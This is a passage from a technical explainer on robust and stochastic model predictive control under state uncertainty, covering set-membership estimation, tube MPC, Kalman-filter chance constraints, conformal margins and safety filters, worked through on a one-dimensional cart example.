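Hans Witsenhausen and Fred Schweppe in 1968, and Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes in 1971, developed set-membership estimation, which estimates a state from bounds on the errors, without probabilities. In the cart example, the disturbance w is again at most 0.1 in size and the sensor error v at most 0.2. The controller starts with the bound [−0.4, 0.4] on the cart's position, commands a movement of 0.5 and then receives a sensor reading of 0.9.

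1. Shift the interval by the movement, which gives [0.1, 0.9].
2. Widen it by the largest disturbance on each side, which gives [0.0, 1.0].
3. Find the positions that could have produced the reading. These are within 0.2 of 0.9, so they form the interval [0.7, 1.1].
4. Keep the overlap, [0.7, 1.0].

The reading has cut the width from 1.0 to 0.3. Nothing smaller would be safe, because every position in the overlap can result from some allowed combination of start, disturbance and sensor error. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2021) defines the same update for nonlinear systems and calls the result the non-falsified set.

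When the cart's state is a point on a line, the set of possible states always has two endpoints, however long the cart runs. In higher dimensions, the set's description can keep growing. For example, if the state consists of a position and a speed and the sensor reads only the position, each reading trims the set along two parallel lines and can add new edges. Discarding old readings would keep the set simple, but it can make the set larger than the last plan allowed for, and the planner may then find no feasible plan.

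Designers therefore replace the exact set with a simpler one that contains it.

- An ellipsoid has a fixed description. With ten states it takes 65 numbers, ten for the centre and 55 for the shape.
- A zonotope is the set of all sums of points taken from several line segments, such as a parallelogram. The prediction step is easy, because widening the set only adds segments to the list. Overlaps are harder, since two zonotopes rarely overlap in another zonotope.
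- A fixed error set is the cheapest choice. The designer computes one shape before the run that always contains the estimation error, and during the run the controller only moves its centre.

All three add states that the readings have in fact ruled out, which leaves the controller less room to move.

### Building the tube

*Robust output feedback model predictive control of constrained linear systems* (Mayne, Rakovic and colleagues, 2006) combines MPC with fixed error sets. The method applies to linear systems x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, y = Cx + v, where w and v have known bounds. For the cart, A, B and C all equal 1. The method has six parts.

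1. **Observer.** The controller updates its estimate x̂ by x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂). This is a Luenberger observer, a copy of the model with a correction towards each reading. The gain L sets the size of the correction.
2. **Error set.** Subtracting the observer from the system gives the estimation error ê = x − x̂, which follows ê⁺ = (A − LC)ê + w − Lv. The action u has cancelled, so the designer can bound the error without knowing what the controller will do. The designer looks for a set E that the error can never leave: if ê is in E, the next error is too, whatever the disturbance and the sensor error.
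3. **Plan and feedback.** The planner works with an error-free copy of the system, x̄⁺ = Ax̄ + Bū. The real action is u = ū + K(x̂ − x̄), which steers the estimate back towards the plan. The gap d = x̂ − x̄ follows d⁺ = (A + BK)d + L(Cê + v), and the designer finds a set D that it can never leave.
4. **Tube.** Since x = x̄ + d + ê, the true state is always within D plus E of the plan. These sets, placed around each planned state, form the tube.
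5. **Tightened limits.** The planner must keep x̄ far enough inside the state limits for the whole tube to fit. It must also leave the actuators enough range for the correction Kd.
6. **Terminal set.** The last planned state must lie in a set where a simple known controller can keep the plan within the tightened limits forever.

For the cart, the simple controller can set ū = 0, which keeps the planned position fixed. Every position within the tightened limits is then a valid terminal state. For a road vehicle, the terminal set would contain only states from which it can still brake in time.

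### Why one feasible plan is enough

A predictive controller is recursively feasible if finding a plan at the first step ensures that it can find one at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one by dropping the first action, which the controller has just carried out, and adding one action of the simple terminal controller at the end. The other N − 1 actions still satisfy the tightened limits and end in the terminal set, and the added action keeps the plan inside that set. This gives the optimiser a valid plan of N steps, though it may find a better one.

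Future readings cannot invalidate this argument, because disturbances and sensor errors affect only d and ê, which always stay within D and E respectively. The system therefore remains safe for all time, because the planned state meets the tightened limits at every step and the true state stays within the tube around it, which keeps the true state within the original limits.

A belief-support shield gives the same lasting protection, but computes every winning support before the run. MPC needs only a terminal set in advance and searches for a route to it during the run. The proof doesn't depend on how good the first action was, so the same optimisation can check actions that a learned policy proposes.

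### The cart in numbers

Let the observer gain be 0.5 and the feedback gain −0.5. The estimation error then follows

ê⁺ = 0.5ê + w − 0.5v.

The last two terms add up to at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If |ê| is at most 0.4, the next error is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the error never leaves [−0.4, 0.4]. The gap between the estimate and the plan follows

d⁺ = 0.5d + 0.5ê + 0.5v.

Here the last two terms add up to at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the same reasoning gives |d| ≤ 0.6. Adding the two bounds gives 1.0. With a limit of 2, the planner may use only positions between −1 and 1, which is half the range.

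The designer can also look at the true deviation from the plan, e = x − x̄, directly. It follows

e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.5ê + w,

where the last two terms add up to at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so |e| ≤ 0.6. If the controller could see x, the equation would be e⁺ = 0.5e + w and the bound 0.2.

| Analysis | Tightening | Positions the planner may use |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 0.2 | −1.8 to 1.8 |
| Noisy sensor, true deviation | 0.6 | −1.4 to 1.4 |
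| Noisy sensor, two sets added | 1.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |

The last two rows have the same controller, cart and sensor. A target at 1.3 is out of reach in one and allowed in the other only because the designer used a different analysis.

For these gains, 0.6 is the smallest tightening that works. Suppose the wind pushes the cart up by 0.1 at every step and the sensor always reads 0.2 too low. The true position settles 0.4 above the estimate, and the estimate settles 0.2 above the plan, so the cart settles 0.6 above the plan.

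The figure of 1.0 covers cases that cannot happen. A reading that is too low makes the estimation error ê larger but makes d smaller, because the estimate falls along with the reading. The bound on d combines two incompatible conditions, an ê of 0.4, which takes a long history of low readings, and an error of 0.2 too high in every reading. If the designer accounts for this connection, the largest possible |d| is 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the sum falls to 0.8. This is still 0.2 too large because it adds two maxima that never occur together. When ê is 0.4, d is only 0.2.

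If the disturbance is bounded by W and the sensor error by V, the two-set method tightens the cart's limit by 4W + 3V. The direct analysis bounds the true deviation by 4W + V, so the two-set method counts the sensor error three times. With W at 0.1, the two-set method leaves the planner no room once V exceeds 0.53, while the direct analysis leaves some until V reaches 1.6.

### One tube instead of two

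With several states, the designer can no longer see how the two errors are connected from a pair of short equations. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, stack ê and d into one vector and compute a single set R that the pair can never leave. The planner's state limits shrink by the largest values of ê + d in R, and its action limits by the largest values of Kd. Because R bounds the two errors jointly, it excludes many combinations that separate sets for ê and d would include.

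They compared this with the scheme of Mayne and colleagues on a system with two states. The older scheme tightened the limits on the two states by 33 and 82 percent more, and the limit on the action by 59 percent more. For the cart, the figures are 67 percent for the position and 50 percent for the movement. The older scheme also had a 41 percent higher cost on average over 1,000 starting points. Those runs had no disturbances and began with a correct estimate, so they show the effect of the tighter limits but not how the two controllers compare under noise.

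The older scheme could start from some states near the limits where the newer one could not. The older planner may choose where each new plan begins, as long as the estimate lies within the tube around that point. Lorenzetti and Pavone's newer scheme starts the first plan at the first estimate, and every later plan at the second state of the previous plan. This makes the optimisation as simple as with a visible state, but after the first step only the feedback K responds to the readings. If a gust carries the cart towards its target, the controller will therefore push it back to the plan.

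The main work before the run is finding R. The pair (ê, d) has twice as many dimensions as the state, so Lorenzetti and Pavone's second example, a wind turbine model with ten states, requires a set in 20 dimensions. The smallest possible R may have infinitely many faces. Lorenzetti and Pavone instead choose the directions of finitely many faces and compute how far out each must lie with a single linear program. This is an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. If no set with those faces exists, the designer adds more. They prove that a finite number is enough and that adding further faces after that never makes the set larger.

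The choice of gains affects the bound on the deviation as much as the analysis does. With an observer gain of 1 and a feedback gain of −1, the cart's true deviation is at most 0.4 instead of 0.6. But the controller may have to correct the planned movement by up to 0.5 in a single step, compared with 0.2 before, so the planner must leave more of the motor's range unused. A controller that also uses the current reading, instead of waiting for the next step, reduces the maximum deviation to 0.3. This is the same margin that gave the limit |y + u| ≤ 1.7 for the cart with only its latest reading.

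An algorithm can also choose the gains. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Output-feedback model predictive control under dynamic uncertainties using integral quadratic constraints*, design the observer and the controller to minimize the resulting constraint tightening. Their method covers linear systems with parts that the model describes only through inequalities between inputs and outputs. These parts can include nonlinear effects.

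### Error bounds from the run itself

A fixed error set has to cover the worst possible history, but in most runs the readings show that the actual error is smaller. For nonlinear systems the gap can be large. Köhler and colleagues note that guaranteed bounds for the extended Kalman filter, a common nonlinear estimator, tend to be too conservative for controllers with safety-critical limits.

Köhler and colleagues calculate a bound on the error during the run. They propose several ways to do so:

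- Compare the readings that the observer predicted with those that arrived. If they agree closely and the system is detectable, meaning that two histories with similar inputs, disturbances and readings must end in similar states, the estimate cannot be far off.
- Search over all histories that fit the last M readings and the bounds, and find the one that ends furthest from the estimate. This uses the exact model and gives tighter bounds, but the search is a nonconvex optimisation, and the bound is valid only if the solver finds the global maximum.
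- Choose the estimate itself so that its error bound is as small as possible, which is a form of moving horizon estimation.

If an error bound calculated from data rises unexpectedly, the rest of the plan may no longer fit within the limits. This could happen if the planner assumed an error of at most 0.35 at the next step and the next calculation gave 0.5. In the first two methods, the controller therefore uses the smaller of the new bound and the one it could predict from the previous step. The bound is then never larger than the plan assumed, which preserves recursive feasibility.

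The cart shows how much this can help. Suppose a reading equals the estimate. The sensor error is at most 0.2, so the estimate is also wrong by at most 0.2. The observer makes no correction and the disturbance adds up to 0.1, so the error at the next step is at most 0.3 instead of 0.4. Suppose the planner then starts a new plan from the estimate and bounds the two errors separately, as Köhler and colleagues do. The tightening is 0.3 for the first planned state, then 0.6, 0.775 and 0.875, and it rises towards 1.0. With the fixed error bound of 0.4, the tightening would be 0.4, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.925, so the good reading reduces it by 0.1 at the first two states and by less after that. Good readings therefore leave more room early in a plan, but not at the far end of a long one, because the planner can't rely on readings it hasn't yet received.

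The tube is now homothetic, meaning that its cross-section changes size along the plan but keeps the same shape. The guarantee requires bounded disturbances, a stable observer, a feedback that can bring neighbouring trajectories together, and a suitable terminal set. Köhler and colleagues demonstrate the reduced conservatism on a simulated ten-state quadrotor. The extra computation is moderate with the first method and considerable with the second.

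### Tubes that adapt to a learned model

The analysis so far assumes that A and B are known. If they are uncertain, the planner can treat the effect of the uncertainty as an extra disturbance. Suppose the cart moves by bu instead of u, with b between 0.8 and 1.2 and |u| at most 1. If the planner assumes b = 1, the mismatch adds a disturbance of at most 0.2 at each step. With perfect measurement of the position, the bound on the total disturbance rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the tightening rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

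Moving the cart reduces this uncertainty. If the controller commands a movement of 1 and the cart moves by 1.05, b must be between 0.95 and 1.15, because the disturbance changes the movement by at most 0.1 in either direction. The planner can then switch to b = 1.05, which limits the mismatch to 0.1. After the designer adjusts the feedback gain to match, the tightening falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Dey, Dhar and Bhasin (2022), in *Adaptive Output Feedback Model Predictive Control*, applied learning of this kind to systems whose state is partly hidden. Their observer estimates the hidden states and the unknown coefficients together. The planner surrounds the predicted estimates with a homothetic tube, then adds a fixed set for the estimation error to get an outer tube that contains the true state. The method covers systems with one input, one output and no disturbances.

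*Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (Dey and Bhasin, 2025) extends the 2022 controller to several inputs and outputs and to bounded disturbances. It also replaces the single error set with one for each time step. These sets shrink as the effect of the wrong initial estimate fades, so the later limits are looser. In a two-state example without disturbances, the new controller could start from a larger region than the 2022 version. In a four-state simulation with two inputs and two outputs, it stayed within all limits even though the initial estimates were off by 6 to 8 units in a range of ±40.

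In the 2025 method, the observer improves its estimate of the coefficients, but this doesn't shrink the tubes, because the constraint tightening still allows for every value in the original set. A single feedback gain also has to stabilise every model in that set, which limits how uncertain the model can be. In the four-state example, the three large uncertain coefficients vary by less than 1 percent. The sets took 183 seconds to prepare, and each control step then took 0.93 seconds on a laptop processor. This could be fast enough for a slow industrial process, but it is too slow for a quadrotor.

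*Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) removes both restrictions. After each reading, the controller discards coefficients and initial states that are inconsistent with the data, then recalculates the tightened limits, the terminal set and the shape of the tube. The feedback gain needs to work only for the current best guess of the model, but each new gain and terminal cost must be compatible with the previous ones so that changing the model cannot undo progress towards the target. If the controller finds no compatible pair, it keeps the old guess and updates only the sets.

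The simulated system had two states, one of them hidden. One coefficient could lie anywhere between −1.1 and −1.3, and another between −3.0 and −3.6. The tube shrank visibly within the first three steps, and the true state stayed inside the outer tube and within the limits. Once the controller had learned enough, it performed better than the same controller without adaptation, which did about as well as an earlier tube controller.

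All three methods assume that the sensor measures without error. The cart's sensor can be off by up to 0.2, so the difference between two readings can be off by up to 0.4, and the disturbance can add another 0.1. An observed movement of 1.05 therefore places b between 0.55 and 1.55, which doesn't narrow its known range. Using adaptive tubes with a noisy sensor would require longer movements or many readings, and proofs that account for the noise.

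### When a bound is wrong

The proofs do not cover disturbances or sensor errors that exceed their bounds. The effect of such an error depends on its kind and on how the controller represents its uncertainty.

Suppose a single gust of 0.5 hits a cart that Lorenzetti and Pavone's controller is holding at a planned position of 1.4. If the cart was exactly on its plan, the gust moves it to 1.9, within the limit. If it was already at the edge of its tube, at 2.0, the gust can move it to 2.4. With the worst allowed errors afterwards, the cart can still be at 2.4 one step later, then at 2.3 and 2.2. The extra deviation fades because both the observer and the feedback halve old errors at every step.

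A gust like this often shows up in the readings. While the bounds hold, a reading can differ from the estimate by at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A larger difference proves that a bound has failed, so it is a useful alarm. The alarm can miss some failures, because an error in the reading can hide part of the gust.

The effect of a false exclusion does not fade from an exact set in the same way. In the interval example, the prediction was [0.0, 1.0]. A reading of 1.4 would allow only positions from 1.2 to 1.6, so the overlap would be empty, which at least clearly signals a problem. Köhler and colleagues warn that a single disturbance outside its bound can empty the set and leave their second method without a solution, while their bounds based on detectability cope better with outliers. A false exclusion can also pass unnoticed. If the cart is at 0.65 and the sensor error is 0.25, the reading is 0.9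 and the controller keeps [0.7, 1.0], which looks normal but does not contain the cart's position.

Slow sensor drift is harder to detect than either. Suppose the sensor's error grows by 0.01 at each step until it reads 0.5 too low, and the wind never pushes by more than 0.09. An accurate sensor would produce the same readings if the wind pushed by up to 0.1, so the interval never becomes empty and the alarm never sounds. Yet with a plan at 1.4 and a steady wind of 0.09, the cart settles at about 2.26. The controller's data don't reveal this, so the operator finds out only from a second sensor, a limit switch or a collision.

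Larger bounds protect against such errors but also tighten the cart's constraint, by 4W + V in total. If a sensor error has no credible hard limit, a designer can instead tighten the constraint according to the error's probability and accept a stated risk of violating it.

### When the optimiser finds no plan

If the optimiser fails at the first step, it has found no plan that keeps the whole tube within the constraints. The cart may be too close to its limit, or the error bounds may be so wide that the tightened limits exclude every position. A better sensor, different gains or a single tube instead of two may fix this. A longer horizon helps only if the plan was too short to reach the terminal set.

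Under the assumptions, the solver can fail later in the run only by running out of time, so any other failure is evidence that an assumption is false. After a timeout, the controller can take the next action of its previous plan and switch to the terminal controller when that plan ends. The proof of recursive feasibility uses this same plan, so the full guarantee still holds. If an error bound has been broken, this fallback may still be the best action available, but the guarantee no longer applies.

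The optimiser can still find a plan after a bound has been broken. In the two-set method of Mayne and colleagues, the estimate must lie within 0.6 of a planned position of at most 1.0, so the optimisation fails as soon as the cart's estimate passes 1.6. Lorenzetti and Pavone's later plans don't use the readings, so their optimiser still finds plans with the cart at 2.4. An operator who takes a solved optimisation as a sign of safety would miss this, so their controller needs a separate alarm on the difference between readings and estimates.

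Adaptive tubes can also become infeasible even when every bound holds, because a new model estimate changes the problem. When this happens, Dey and Bhasin's 2026 method returns to the previous estimate, keeps what the data have ruled out, enlarges the sets just enough to include that estimate, and solves again. They prove that a plan then exists. The operator would see the controller keep running while its model estimate stops changing. If that happens at every step, the controller remains safe but no longer improves its model.

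## Predictive control when errors are random

A satellite positioning receiver usually makes small errors and occasionally large ones, with no upper bound on their size. With such a sensor, a predictive controller can use a probability distribution over states instead of a set of possible states. The simplest case is a linear system with normally distributed errors, because a mean and a covariance then describe the belief exactly.

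### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the Bayes update for a linear system with normal errors. A normal belief stays normal after every action and reading, so the controller only has to store a mean and a variance. With several state variables, these become a mean vector and a covariance matrix, which also records how the errors in different variables vary together.

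In the cart example, suppose the disturbance w and the sensor error v both have mean zero, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. Let the current belief have mean m and variance P. Updating it takes three steps.

1. Predict. The mean becomes m + u and the variance becomes P̂ = P + 0.05².
2. Compare. The gain L = P̂ / (P̂ + 0.1²) is large when the prediction is less certain than the reading.
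3. Correct. The new mean is m + u + L(y − m − u), and the new variance is (1 − L)P̂.

After a few steps the variances settle. The prediction then has a variance of 0.0064. The correction, with a gain of 0.39, reduces this to 0.0039, and the next disturbance adds 0.0025, which brings it back to 0.0064. After the correction, the filter's error therefore has a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.1 for a single reading.

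The readings and actions affect the mean but not the variance, so the designer can calculate every future variance before the run. This was not possible for the intervals in the bounded case, because a lucky reading could shrink them.

### From a probability to a margin

Suppose the true position is normally distributed around the planned position x̄ with standard deviation σ. The chance constraint Pr(x > 2) ≤ δ is then the same as

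x̄ ≤ 2 − zσ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ. It is 2.33 for 1 percent and 3.72 for 0.01 percent. The planner can now ignore the randomness and plan against the stricter limit, as a tube controller does.

The filter's error accounts for only part of σ. Farina, Giulioni and colleagues (2014), in *An MPC approach to output-feedback control of stochastic linear discrete-time systems*, split the deviation from the plan into two parts:

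x − x̄ = (x − x̂) + (x̂ − x̄).

The first is the filter's error, and the second is the movement of the estimate x̂, which shifts with each new reading in a way the planner can't predict. A feedback gain of −0.5 halves the gap between x̂ and its planned value at every step, while the filter's next correction adds a variance of L²(P̂ + 0.01) = 0.0025. The gap's variance V therefore settles at 0.0033, the solution of V = 0.25V + 0.0025.

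A Kalman filter's error is uncorrelated with its estimate, as *Linear Controller Design for Chance Constrained Systems* (2014) notes, so their variances add. The total is 0.0072, which gives a σ of 0.085 and a margin of 2.33 × 0.085 = 0.20 for 99 percent safety at each step. The opposite limit, at −2, is too far away to affect this margin. A designer who counted only the filter's error would use a margin of 0.145, and the actual risk would be 4.4 percent.

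| What the margin covers | Margin | Positions the planner may use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement, 99 percent at each step | 0.13 | −1.87 to 1.87 |
| Noisy sensor, 99 percent at each step | 0.20 | −1.80 to 1.80 |
| Noisy sensor, 99 percent over 100 steps | 0.32 | −1.68 to 1.68 |
| Noisy sensor, every case within the error bounds | 0.60 | −1.40 to 1.40 |

The last row comes from the bounded case, where the bounds of 0.1 and 0.2 are twice the standard deviations used here. Normal errors exceed such bounds almost 5 percent of the time, yet the bounded analysis needs three times the margin because it must cover a wind that always blows the same way and a sensor that always errs in the same direction. Independent errors mostly cancel. The Kalman filter explains little of the difference, since with the same filter and feedback the worst case is still 0.56. If the errors are normal and independent,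 a margin of 0.6 keeps the total risk below 1 percent for about 11 billion steps.

The risk depends heavily on whether the errors are independent from one step to the next. A steady wind of 0.05, only one standard deviation, keeps the cart 0.18 off its plan on average. With a margin of 0.20, this raises the risk at each step from 1 percent to about 30 percent.

### Dividing the risk

To be 99 percent safe over 100 steps, the designer can use the union bound and allow a risk of 0.0001 at each step. This gives the margin of 3.72 × 0.085 = 0.32 in the table. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, note that this bound is conservative in general. It is only slightly conservative for a cart that stays at its tightened limit, because a cart that is over the limit at one step has only about a 15 percent chance of still being over it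 at the next. Counting such repeats only once reduces the margin from 0.316 to 0.313.

Equal shares of the risk waste more when the plan is near the limit only briefly. Suppose the cart comes close to the limit for 10 of the 100 steps and otherwise stays at least 0.5 away, where the risk per step is at most about two in a billion. The ten close steps can then use 0.001 each, and their margin falls to 0.26.

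The steps that will come close to a constraint aren't known in advance. In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed a simple remedy called iterative risk allocation. It starts with equal shares of the allowed risk and finds the best plan, then moves unused risk from steps with room to spare to steps that are at their limit. It repeats this until the plan stops improving. The shares always add up to the same total, so the planner can stop after any round and still have a valid plan.

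Risk can also be divided unevenly among obstacles. With a wall on each side and a total risk of 1 percent, equal shares give each wall a margin of 0.22. If the vehicle is near one wall, the planner can assign almost all the risk to that wall and reduce its margin to 0.20. Going around a pillar is harder to plan because the planner must choose, for every step, one face of the pillar for the vehicle to stay outside. It needs to assign risk only to that face, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of steps.

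### Why the next plan may not exist

A tube controller can always find another plan because its errors stay within a known bounded set. No such set exists for normally distributed errors, because they can be arbitrarily large. *Stochastic receding horizon control with output feedback and bounded control inputs* (2010) points out that unbounded noise will push the state out of any bounded region at some time, with probability one. A controller that starts every plan from its latest estimate will therefore eventually reach an estimate from which no plan satisfies the constraints.

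For a cart held at 1.80, this happens often. A plan that starts from the estimate needs the estimate to be below 2 − 2.33 × 0.062 = 1.855, and the estimate is above that 18 percent of the time.

Cannon and colleagues avoided the problem in 2012 by assuming errors that are random but also bounded. Farina and colleagues allow unbounded errors and let the controller choose between two starting points at every step:

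- the latest estimate, with only the filter's variance
- the position that the previous plan predicted for this step, with the larger variance predicted for it

The second option always works, for the same reason as with tubes, as long as the terminal condition limits the variance as well as the mean. Farina and colleagues prove that if the first problem has a solution, all the later ones do too, and that the chance constraints hold at every step.

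Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues (2022), in *LQG for Constrained Linear Systems*, always use the predicted position. The readings affect only the objective, which the planner calculates for the cart's likely path from its current estimate. A gust towards the target can therefore change the plan, which it cannot do in Lorenzetti and Pavone's scheme. Computation takes about as long as in ordinary MPC. With a suitable design, the controller matches the best unconstrained controller whenever that controller already respects the limits.

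The guarantee of Muntwiler and colleagues applies to the probability calculated at the start of the run. Suppose the plan is at 1.80 and the estimate rises to 1.95. Given the observations so far, the cart now has a 21 percent chance of being over the limit, but the optimiser still finds a plan because the planned position has not moved. In the 18 percent of steps when the estimate is above 1.855, the current risk is above 1 percent, and safer steps bring the average back down. Ho and colleagues objected to the same kind of averaging in the rover example. With normally distributed errors, however, no controller can guarantee a risk below 1 percent in every belief, because a single reading can move the estimate by any amount.

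*Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) does restart from the Kalman estimate, and proves a probabilistic form of recursive feasibility.

Motors have a similar problem, since linear feedback will eventually require more than any motor can deliver. One remedy Farina and colleagues suggest is to treat the motor's limit as another chance constraint, with a very small probability of violation. But a real motor cannot exceed its maximum, so when the feedback requires more, the cart moves differently than the proof assumes.

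### Moving to get a better reading

In the linear examples, every route gives the same variance, so the controller has no reason to change its route to get better readings. This changes when the quality of the readings depends on the state. Robert Platt and colleagues illustrated this case in 2010 with the light-dark problem. Moss and colleagues later used a version of that problem to test ConstrainedZero.

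Suppose the cart's belief about its position has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the cart has to stop within 0.3 of position 0. It can move up to about one unit per step. A light at position 5 makes the sensor's standard deviation 0.1 there, and the readings are useless everywhere else.

| Route | Steps | Standard deviation on arrival | Chance of stopping within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 2 | 0.50 | 45% |
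| To the light, then back | 8 | 0.15 | 96% |

A predictive controller that plans only with the mean would never take the second route, because that route first leads away from the goal. Platt and colleagues added the variance to the state that the planner controls. Future readings are unknown, so the belief could develop in many ways. They therefore assumed, for planning, that every future reading will exactly match its predicted value. The mean then follows the plan, the filter's equations give the variance, and an ordinary trajectory optimiser can handle both. When real readings push the belief away from its predicted path, the robot plans again.

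The assumption leaves the movement of the estimate out of the calculation. In the cart's original problem, this would be the mistake that raises the risk from 1 to 4.4 percent, so a planner with safety limits has to include the variance of that movement. When the method evaluates a plan, it also cannot count the benefit of reacting to a surprise, such as turning back if the light reveals a dead end.

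### Planning the variance as well as the path

Two planners from 2026 plan the variance, but neither includes the effect of noisy readings, so neither would send the robot to the light. In *PRISM* (Rose, Jewison and How, 2026), the robot measures its state exactly and only its movements are noisy. The "belief" is the planner's prediction of where the robot will be.

In PRISM, the robot first hovers until feedback reduces the spread of its position to a fixed level. The method then enlarges the obstacles by the margin for that spread and plans a single path through the remaining space, as if there were no noise. A final optimisation shortens the path and adjusts the mean and spread together.

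Rose and colleagues prove that every path the planner returns satisfies its chance constraints. They also prove that the planner finds a path in finite time if the robot starts and ends at rest, its initial spread fits in the free space around it, the spread allowed at the goal is not too small, and the passages are still wide enough after the obstacles are enlarged.

In two-dimensional simulations of a quadrotor flying among scattered obstacles, the planner found a path whenever the start met these conditions. For starts in motion with a large spread, which the theorem doesn't cover, it succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of cases, while every other method succeeded in less than 45 percent. After four to five minutes of preparation for each environment, the planner took 0.65 seconds on average to find a first path. The final optimisation took a median of about six seconds more.

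The risk limit in these tests was 0.01 per 0.2-second step. The median path lasted 9.8 seconds, or 49 steps, so the union bound guarantees only that the total risk is at most 0.49. The actual risk is probably far lower, since a path is seldom close to an obstacle at every step, but a user who wants 99 percent safety for the whole flight has to set a much stricter limit.

*Terminal Matters* (Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas, 2026) considers noise that depends on the action and has no known formula. A robot arm pushes an object up to 1,000 times, and a neural network learns the mean and variance of each push's effect. The planner then favors routes that end with the object close to the goal and with little uncertainty. With a toy truck that can roll when pushed from some sides, the planner chose a longer route with more predictable pushes.

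For a goal of radius r centred on g, they prove

Pr(reaching the goal) ≥ 1 − (‖x̄ − g‖² + tr P) / r²,

where x̄ is the expected final state and tr P is the sum of the variances. This follows from Markov's inequality and is loose. For the cart's route past the light, it guarantees 75 percent, when the true figure is 96. For the direct route, it guarantees nothing.

The planner reached the goal more often than all the baselines on every object. But in the parking task, a version that ignored the variance and penalised only the expected distance from the goal's centre did about as well, so much of the improvement there may come from aiming at the middle of the goal instead of stopping at its edge. Zhong and colleagues plan each sequence of actions without using observations along the way, and leave feedback during execution for future work.

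### Margins from recorded errors

The margins calculated so far depend on the tails of the normal distribution, where designers have the least data. If both of the cart's standard deviations are 20 percent larger than assumed, the risk at a margin of 0.20 rises from 1 to 2.6 percent. At the margin for 100 steps, the bound on the total risk rises from 1 to almost 10 percent.

Farina and colleagues give a version that uses only the variance and holds for any distribution. It uses Cantelli's inequality to replace z with √((1 − δ)/δ), which is 9.95 instead of 2.33 for a risk of 1 percent. The cart's margin becomes 0.85, which is larger than in the bounded case. To satisfy the constraint with 99 percent probability over 100 steps, the margin would be 8.5, and no position would be allowed. In their own scalar example, with uniformly distributed errors, the Cantelli margin is smaller than the worst-case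 margin only if the permitted risk is above 1.7 percent.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors, so it avoids most of this loss and does not assume that the errors are normally distributed. Vogel and colleagues use it as follows.

1. Record the disturbances of M separate runs, and calculate how far each would have pushed the system from its plan at every step.
2. Give each run a score, which is its largest deviation at any step, measured relative to the usual spread at that step. A separate set of recordings supplies the usual spread.
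3. Sort the scores and choose the one at position (1 − δ)(M + 1), rounded up. The margins are the deviations that this score allows.

If the new run is drawn in the same way as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 scores, so it stays within the chosen score with probability at least 1 − δ. Each score covers a whole run, so the designer doesn't need the union bound, and errors within a run may depend on each other. A steady wind, for example, doesn't invalidate the guarantee as long as it was as common in the recorded runs as in new ones.

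The method also works with noisy measurements if the designer has samples of the sensor noise. Collecting them usually requires a more accurate sensor during calibration, because finding the error of a reading requires knowing the true state.

The probability in this guarantee is taken over both the recorded runs and the new run. For 99 percent safety, the method needs at least 99 recorded runs, and with exactly 99 it uses the largest score. If many teams each recorded 99 runs and then made one new run, at most 1 percent of the new runs would exceed their margins. But a single team keeps using one margin, and there is a 37 percent chance that its new runs would exceed that margin more than 1 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance that they would exceed it more than 3 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that this risk is at most 1 percent, the team needs 299 recorded runs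 if it still uses the largest score. Vogel and colleagues note that their results can be converted to this stronger form.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, apply the idea to model error instead of sensor noise. They draw planning problems at random, each with its own obstacles, start and goal, and measure how far the real robot strays from the path that the model predicts. They use the resulting distance as the margin for new problems. Their probability is taken over planning problems as well as calibration data, so the guarantee need not hold for each problem separately. A robot that always fails in one building in ten and never in the others satisfies a 90 percent guarantee.

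In simulation, a quadrotor completed about 80 percent of its planned tasks when the required success rate was 30 percent, and all of them when the required rate was 90 percent. Without a margin, it completed about 55 percent. These figures count only problems for which the planner found a path, and the theorem doesn't account for that selection. If the planner solved half the problems and all the allowed failures fell in that half, only 80 percent of the executed plans would succeed under a 90 percent guarantee. The theorem also requires the largest deviation over every control sequence that works in the model, but the experiments tried ten sequences per problem. The margin can therefore be too small for an untried sequence, although Natraj and colleagues found no shortfall in their tests.

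## Filtering the actions of a learned controller

A policy trained to maximize reward can be good at its task and still push a machine past its limits. A designer who cannot prove the policy safe can place a safety filter between the policy and the machine. At every step, the policy proposes an action, and the filter uses a model of the dynamics to find the action closest to the proposal that keeps a safety condition true. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. The policy can then be any neural network, because the safety proof covers only the filter, its model and the estimator that supplies the state.

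A finite-state shield does this by removing actions from a list. Continuous actions have no list, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all actions u that satisfy the safety condition.

The safe action closest to the policy's choice may be a poor one for the task. If a policy steers hard around a pillar and the filter softens the turn, the robot may end up facing the pillar, safe but unable to continue. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, note that a filter may also destabilize the controller it corrects.

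### One step on the cart

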